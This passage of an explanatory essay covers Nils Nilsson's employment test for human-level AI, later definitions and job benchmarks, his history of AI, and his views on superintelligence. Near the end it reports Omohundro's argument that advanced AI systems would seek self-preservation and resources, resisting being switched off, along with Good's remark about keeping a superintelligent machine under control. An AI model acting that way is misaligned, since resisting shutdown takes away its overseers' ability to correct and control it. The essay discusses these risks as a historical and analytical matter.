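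At least eight of the 22 jobs are manual, including farm worker, engine assembler and home health aide. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) leaves such work out. Its tests cover the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person, and it distinguishes human-level AI in this sense from "economy-level" AI, which would have the specialised skills of a whole workforce. In *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart object that leaving out physical work is a value judgement that ranks the mental above the physical.

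A person who loses the use of both hands is no less intelligent but could not help a roofer, which is a good reason to judge intelligence separately from physical ability. Nilsson had allowed for this in 1996, when he challenged researchers to build an office robot that could do any task people might reasonably expect of it, given its sensors and moving parts. The employment test does not account for physical limits, so a machine may score low because of them rather than because it lacks intelligence.

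### Objections to measuring AI against people

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida rejected human-level AI as a goal. They argued that it might be too modest, since programs already beat people at many things, that aeroplanes fly without imitating birds, and that there was no shortage of humans. Nilsson answered that there were still many human skills nobody knew how to automate. Researchers would keep trying, he wrote, because machines might cost less than employees and because computer models help to explain the brain. These reasons explain why people will pursue the goal but not why they should. The aeroplane comparison is no objection to the employment test, because the test measures only results and a machine can pass without working as a person does.

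In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes the 2005 essay and argues against making human-like AI the goal. When machines can substitute for workers, he says, the workers lose bargaining power. Governments could share out the machines' output, but people no longer needed for production would be in a weak position to defend their share. He prefers machines that extend what people can do. Jet engines, for example, made each pilot far more productive, and demand for air travel grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

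Jet engines and microscopes would score zero on the employment test. Brynjolfsson's argument is a serious objection to Nilsson's goal but a weaker one to his measure, since anyone who worries about workers' bargaining power has good reason to track how many jobs machines can do.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues question the choice of paid work. The employment test counts a home health aide's work but not the same care from an unpaid daughter. This omission hardly affects the score, because a machine that could do one could do the other, but leaving out abilities that nobody pays for matters more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the best defence of economic definitions, which is that they measure what society cares about, the effect on work.

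### Later definitions

A few writers took up Nilsson's proposal. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, quoted the summary of his essay as the "pragmatic" goal for a shared research plan. They thought human intelligence was too varied to build a detailed measure of it yet. Muehlhauser adopted the employment test as a working definition that "will do for now".

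OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues group this definition with Nilsson's test because both rest on economic value, but that doesn't show that OpenAI borrowed from him. OpenAI's definition requires systems to outperform people, whereas Nilsson's test requires only acceptable work.

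Other definitions of human-level AI measure money instead of jobs. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Nilsson's criterion alongside a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it has systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Suleyman, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposed asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. These thresholds are easy to check, but a company could make $100 billion from a popular product that can't do any human job.

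Andrew Ng, whose Stanford robot project Nilsson admired, proposed a test that is closer to the employment test. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) would give either a machine or a skilled professional a computer with a web browser and Zoom, then assign them work. He had knowledge work in mind, so his test excludes jobs such as roofer's helper.

### Tests on real work

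Nobody has run the employment test on all of Nilsson's list, but researchers have tested AI on work that people were paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

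The 2.5% figure is for the best agent as of October 2025. Mazeika and colleagues found that models were steadily improving, so it is a poor guide to newer agents.

A score on the index doesn't measure the share of jobs, or even of remote jobs, that AI can do. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical labour, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also made sure that each brief and its files contained everything needed to do the project, whereas an employee often has to find out what the project is. The main score gives small and large projects equal weight, though the index also includes the dollar value of the projects completed, out of a total of $143,991.

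Nilsson's test also depends on what counts as doing a job "acceptably". In early trials of the index, evaluators used a detailed checklist for each project, but a piece of design could satisfy its checklist and still fall below professional standards. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had evaluators judge each piece of work as a whole.

Progress on manual work is harder to express as a fraction of jobs. In about 2010, the Foresight Institute's *AI* judged that no robot could come close to making coffee in an unfamiliar house, let alone passing what it called the "Nilsson Test". It expected robots to become usable in another decade and skilful in the decade after that. At about the same time, Nilsson reported that Ng's robot at Stanford, STAIR, picked up unfamiliar objects 87.8% of the time. A person who failed that often, about one time in eight, would not keep a job as a dishwasher, which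 is one of the 22 jobs.

### One system that can learn any job

Nilsson's research strategy predated his test. When he proposed general-purpose robots in the 1970s and 1980s, possible sponsors sometimes asked, "Just exactly what is your robot going to do?" He recalled that the answer "general purpose" seldom satisfied them. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how the field had moved from programs with general problem-solving ability to "performance programs" that were expert in one narrow area, and he thought it was about to move back. He expected the new general programs to use the specialised ones as tools, as people do, and he called systems that could learn to do this "habile".

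Nilsson's 1996 office robot had to stay on the job for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming. Its builders could not foresee every errand, so it would have to plan and learn tasks it had not been programmed to do. In his 2005 essay, Nilsson extended the idea from one office to every job. He said researchers should start with a system that has "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities", including the ability to learn, and then teach it.

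Nilsson traced this approach to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that researchers write a program to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. Marvin Minsky added in 1961 that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each solvable with simple combinations of methods from the one before. Otherwise, Minsky thought, researchers would have to give the system advanced resources at the start or repeat something like evolution. Nilsson thought researchers had tried both and produced useful tools but not human-level AI. He liked a list by the roboticist Rodney Brooks as a starting point for the education: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old.

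Today's large language models match the system Nilsson wanted in several ways. Companies train them on an enormous amount of text before anyone gives them a job. The same model can draft a contract or write a program from instructions in ordinary language. It can also use search engines and other software as tools, which makes it habile in Nilsson's sense. On the Remote Labor Index, the same agents attempt projects in all 23 categories.

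Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found similar breadth when they tested AI on over 3,000 text-based job tasks, using more than 17,000 evaluations by people who do those jobs. They saw little evidence that AI's abilities surge on a few tasks at a time. Such surges would be more likely if companies were automating one occupation after another with special-purpose systems.

But the models got there by a different route from the one Nilsson recommended, which was a graded course for a childlike program. Their first training resembles the alternative he thought had failed, giving a system advanced resources at the start, although the models' resources are themselves learned. The models also acquired Brooks's abilities in a different order, writing like educated adults long before robots had the dexterity of a six-year-old.

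Language models differ most from Nilsson's system in what they learn at work. A new paralegal gets better with every case, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, while customers use it. The model can read its instructions and keep notes, but lasting improvement mostly comes when the developer trains a new version, which is equivalent to sending Nilsson's office robot back to the factory.

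## How did Nilsson tell the history of AI, and what did he expect next?

In the last chapter of *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Nilsson returned to the employment test and the idea of educating a machine. The rest of the book is a history of the field, from Greek myths about self-moving tools to the driverless cars of the 2000s. Nilsson argued in the book that machines become intelligent by degrees and by many different methods, and that no single theory of AI was likely to emerge.

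### Intelligence as a matter of degree

Nilsson defined intelligence as the quality that lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment." He placed "smart cameras" and many animals at the primitive end of a continuum and humans at the other end. Because different environments require different abilities, he thought there were several continua, none with sharp breaks. A chess program can rank far above people on one continuum while having none of the abilities measured by the others.

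Nilsson's definition of AI was broad enough to include some control engineering, statistics and linguistics. He also gave no date in his history for when machines became intelligent. The definition concerns only how well a machine acts, so he did not have to decide whether it truly understands what it does. He treated consciousness similarly. He expected researchers one day to build machines that argue convincingly that they are conscious, and he wrote that he would have to accept the claim, just as he accepted the same claim from his readers.

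The definition leaves open who decides what is appropriate. A program that trades shares at other people's expense functions appropriately for its owner but not for those people.

### Why progress stalled

Nilsson's main technical explanation for AI's setbacks is the combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program can choose among b actions at each step and has to look d steps ahead. If it tries every sequence, the number of situations it generates is

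b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1)

With three choices at each step, a search ten steps deep generates 88,572 situations, which computers in the 1960s could handle. With ten choices and twenty steps, it generates more than 10^20, and a machine that generated a billion situations a second would need over 3,000 years. Heuristics reduce the number of choices to try. If they cut ten choices to four, the same machine finishes in about 25 minutes. But the growth is still exponential, and searching ten steps further would take almost fifty years.

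Critics used this problem to explain why AI programs worked on small examples and failed on large ones. Sir James Lighthill made the point in a report that led to funding difficulties for AI in Britain. So did Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who ran the DARPA office responsible for AI from 1987 to 1989 and cut AI research, including one of Nilsson's own projects. Nilsson still called Schwartz's assessment one of the most penetrating, but he answered that the theory describes the worst case and that a program can often settle for a good solution instead of the best one. Better estimates also let programs solve larger problems than Schwartz had expected. Schwartz thought it infeasible to search every position of the 15-tile sliding puzzle. In 1996, Richard Korf and a co-author found the shortest solutions to a set of random 24-tile puzzles, which have about a trillion times as many positions.

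Expert systems lacked common sense, and faster search could not fix that. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, reportedly told the medical program MYCIN that a male patient had undergone amniocentesis, a test done during pregnancy, and the program accepted the entry.

The difficulties also divided researchers. Drew McDermott of Yale, once a prominent advocate of logic in AI, concluded in 1987 that much reasoning is not deduction, since people adopt plans they can't prove will work. Nilsson took the other side, but he thought the dispute had improved how the field used logic. He believed a young field needed both "neats", who wanted programs based on theory, and "scruffies", who built whatever worked.

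Nilsson dated the "AI winter", a slump in funding and interest, to the mid- to late 1980s. Sponsors had expected far too much, and he partly blamed researchers who had a motive to exaggerate. DARPA's budget for basic AI and its Strategic Computing programme fell from $47 million in 1987 to $31 million in 1989, and several AI companies closed. Nilsson called it a season "not of hibernation but of renewed efforts to carry on."

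The historian Thomas Haigh took a similar view in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, writing that AI became more interesting once people stopped caring about it. Faggella's 2015 article *AI is So Hot, We've Forgotten All About the AI Winter*, based on an interview with Nilsson, instead dates the winter to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The book's date is more plausible, because Haigh argued in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, in the same magazine, that the AI community grew steadily during the 1970s.

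In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of AI's booms and busts, Garvey (2018) gives exaggeration a larger role than Nilsson did. To show the founders' ambition, Nilsson quoted Herbert Simon's 1957 statement that there were already machines that could think, learn and create. Garvey quotes it as one of the promises that won the field its military funding. He argues that when such promises lost their value, Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford revived American funding in the 1980s by presenting a Japanese computing project as a threat. Part of Garvey's evidence is an interview with Feigenbaum that Nilsson conducted in 2007. If Garvey is right, overstatement was a normal way to get funding for AI research and not just a lapse by some researchers.

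During the AI winter, many researchers turned from "strong AI", the attempt to match human intelligence, to "weak AI", which aims to help people think. Nilsson regretted this shift and thought that worry about respectability had held the field back. He had met that worry in 1961, when he interviewed at SRI and a researcher there warned him that work on neural networks was premature and could damage his reputation.

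### Neural networks in a history finished in 2009

Neural networks, the subject of Nilsson's first book, take up only about 3% of *The Quest*. He described the machines of the 1960s and the revival of the 1980s, when researchers popularised backpropagation, a way to train multilayer networks by calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. In the chapter on machine learning, neural networks take up about as much space as decision trees, which classify things through a series of questions. Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one fact depends on others, have their own chapter.

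That was a reasonable balance in 2009. The boom in neural networks began afterwards, and by 2018 Garvey listed breakthroughs in image recognition, Go and poker. Nilsson had written that AI researchers still did not know what strategies people used to choose among the nearly 361 moves available to a Go player.

He had also described some of the work that led to the boom. Geoffrey Hinton and others had built layered models of the brain's cortex that learned to classify images, and Nilsson asked whether such models could learn "to understand, to reason, to plan, and to select actions". Large neural networks have since learned to do all four. By about 2012, Nilsson thought that Hinton, Andrew Ng and others working on such models were on the right track.

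Two other passages describe something like the language models that came later. Schwartz had written that computers could absorb the contents of all the world's libraries if they learned to organise disordered information for themselves. Nilsson imagined a "conversational Google" that could discuss every page on the web. He used it to answer the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that AI would need a body very much like a person's. Nilsson replied that the internet would be such a program's body.

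Nilsson advised researchers to study history because better technology can make abandoned ideas workable. Neural networks became the best example of this.

### An insider's history

Nilsson called himself an "insider". In his preface he quoted Allen Newell, who wrote in 1982 that the time for objective histories of AI was "certainly not yet". "Perhaps it is now," Nilsson answered. If he meant histories by professional historians, that was premature. According to *An introduction to the history of AI*, they have only recently given the subject sustained attention.

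The roboticist Rodney Brooks called the book "the definitive intellectual history of Artificial Intelligence research" in an endorsement for Cambridge University Press. He is hardly a neutral judge, since his own robots appear in it. In *Nils J. Nilsson, The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, a review for a philosophy journal, Gündüz (2019) recommended the book to academic and general readers and praised its short, sequential accounts. Gündüz took the book's main topic to be whether programs can learn for themselves and become autonomous, but that is only a small part of it. A 2013 reviewer on the blog Sky Blue Trades found the book about as comprehensive as its size allowed but more fragmentary as it approached the present.

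Garvey makes the more serious criticism that insiders wrote most histories of AI, usually "from a narrowly American perspective", and he lists Nilsson's among them. Wolfgang Bibel, a German AI researcher who had read Nilsson's manuscript, began a talk with the book and then offered his own European history. Bibel (2012), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Historical Perspective*, started with Konrad Zuse, who built a computer in 1941 and wrote a chess program a few years later.

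The complaint that Nilsson's history has an American perspective is partly fair. He covered a robot built in Edinburgh and gave Japan's computing project most of a chapter. But DARPA's Strategic Computing programme has a whole chapter, while Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT share about a page.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Nilsson was confident that researchers would achieve human-level AI. He discussed educating a childlike program, as well as two routes described by McCarthy: imitating the workings of the brain, or writing programs that behave intelligently by any means. McCarthy thought both would eventually succeed and the only question was which would do so first. Following the first route, a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha had simulated a network the size of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons. Nilsson hoped that such work and more abstract models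 of the cortex would converge.

He then turned to what might follow. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even Schwartz, the sceptic, thought that superintelligence could quickly follow the first success. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge expected superintelligence by 2030 and called its arrival a "singularity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045.

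Nilsson found some of Kurzweil's predictions "rather outlandish" but left readers to judge the idea for themselves. He did not discuss Good's condition about control. He mentioned the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and quoted its aim of confronting "both the opportunity and the risk".

A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, complained in *Nils Nilsson's AI History* that Nilsson never explained what "the risk" was. The reader also thought Nilsson wrongly implied that Ben Goertzel, whom he named as director of research, ran the institute. The reader found no mention of "friendliness", the forum's term for AI that is safe for people, even under another name.

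The first complaint is accurate about the passage on the institute, but Nilsson did cover the idea of friendliness a few pages later, when he described the views of Steve Omohundro. Omohundro, an AI researcher, expected advanced systems to seek self-preservation and resources whatever goals people gave them. For example, a machine told to prove theorems will prove more of them if nobody switches it off and it has more computers. Omohundro therefore wanted developers to build in human values from the start.

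Nilsson called these concerns valid. His one objection was that people would first have to agree on what human values are, which would be hard because disagreements about values often lead to wars. He did not consider how developers could make a machine adopt those values, or how anyone could check that it had.

### The dangers he took seriously

Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, held that computers should not do work that requires wisdom, such as judging court cases, even if they could. Nilsson replied by asking why a machine shouldn't judge cases if it really could do so with human compassion and wisdom. He was more worried about people using machines for tasks before the machines were competent. One answer to his question is that a defendant may want a judge whom others can hold responsible, however good the machine's verdicts are.

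He also worried about society's dependence on software. Fewer and fewer people understand it, he wrote, so everyone else is in the "precarious position" of having to trust it.

Other dangers appear in the book only briefly. Nilsson quoted Schwartz's fear that dictators could rule through robot armies and police that needed few human recruits. That danger comes from robots that obey, but Nilsson went straight on to Omohundro's concern that machines would pursue aims of their own. He also described Ronald Arkin's attempt to program an "artificial conscience" for military robots and Arkin's claim that such robots might behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Nilsson added only that many people think it unethical for humans or robots to be on a battlefield at all.

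On jobs, Nilsson repeated the core of his 1984 argument and added the economist Robin Hanson's image of tasks as land and machines as a rising sea. The sea first covers the tasks that machines do most cheaply, and the work left to people becomes more valuable. If machines take over every task, wages fall too low to live on, but a small part of the new wealth would be enough to keep everyone in comfort. Nilsson called this an "optimistic note" and wrote only that society would have to find ways to share the wealth.

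### Dates and probabilities

In the book, Nilsson said only that human-level AI would probably arrive this century. He was more specific around the start of 2012, when Alexander Kruel was asking AI researchers about risk. Nilsson replaced Kruel's question about human-level intelligence with the question of when AI would be able to do around 80% of jobs as well as people or better. Assuming that no catastrophe halted progress, he gave a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.

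Those dates were five, 15 and 30 years later than the medians in AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, which were 2025, 2035 and 2070 for the respondents who answered in full. Different milestones may explain part of the gap, because Kruel generally asked about science, mathematics, engineering and programming, while the jobs Nilsson considered included manual work.

Nilsson also discussed AI's likely impact over the next 10 to 20 years in a podcast interview published by Emerj (2015). The interviewer, Faggella, reported no new dates in his article, but he wrote that Nilsson was amused that people who once complained AI wasn't good enough were now saying it was "too good".

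Kruel also asked how quickly a human-level machine could make itself massively superhuman. Nilsson put the chance at 5% within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. But he gave a 0.01% chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction this century. Most of Kruel's other respondents also found extinction implausible.

Nilsson thought machines would probably become superhuman but were very unlikely to be fatal, and he did not explain why he thought the risk was so low. This may be partly because he measured "superhuman" by the employment test, and a machine could excel at every job without being able to overpower humanity. He thought nuclear terrorism and environmental problems such as global warming were greater threats this century. Even so, he thought awareness of AI risk was too low, and he wanted spending on safety to rise slightly right away and then vastly as human-level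 AI approached.
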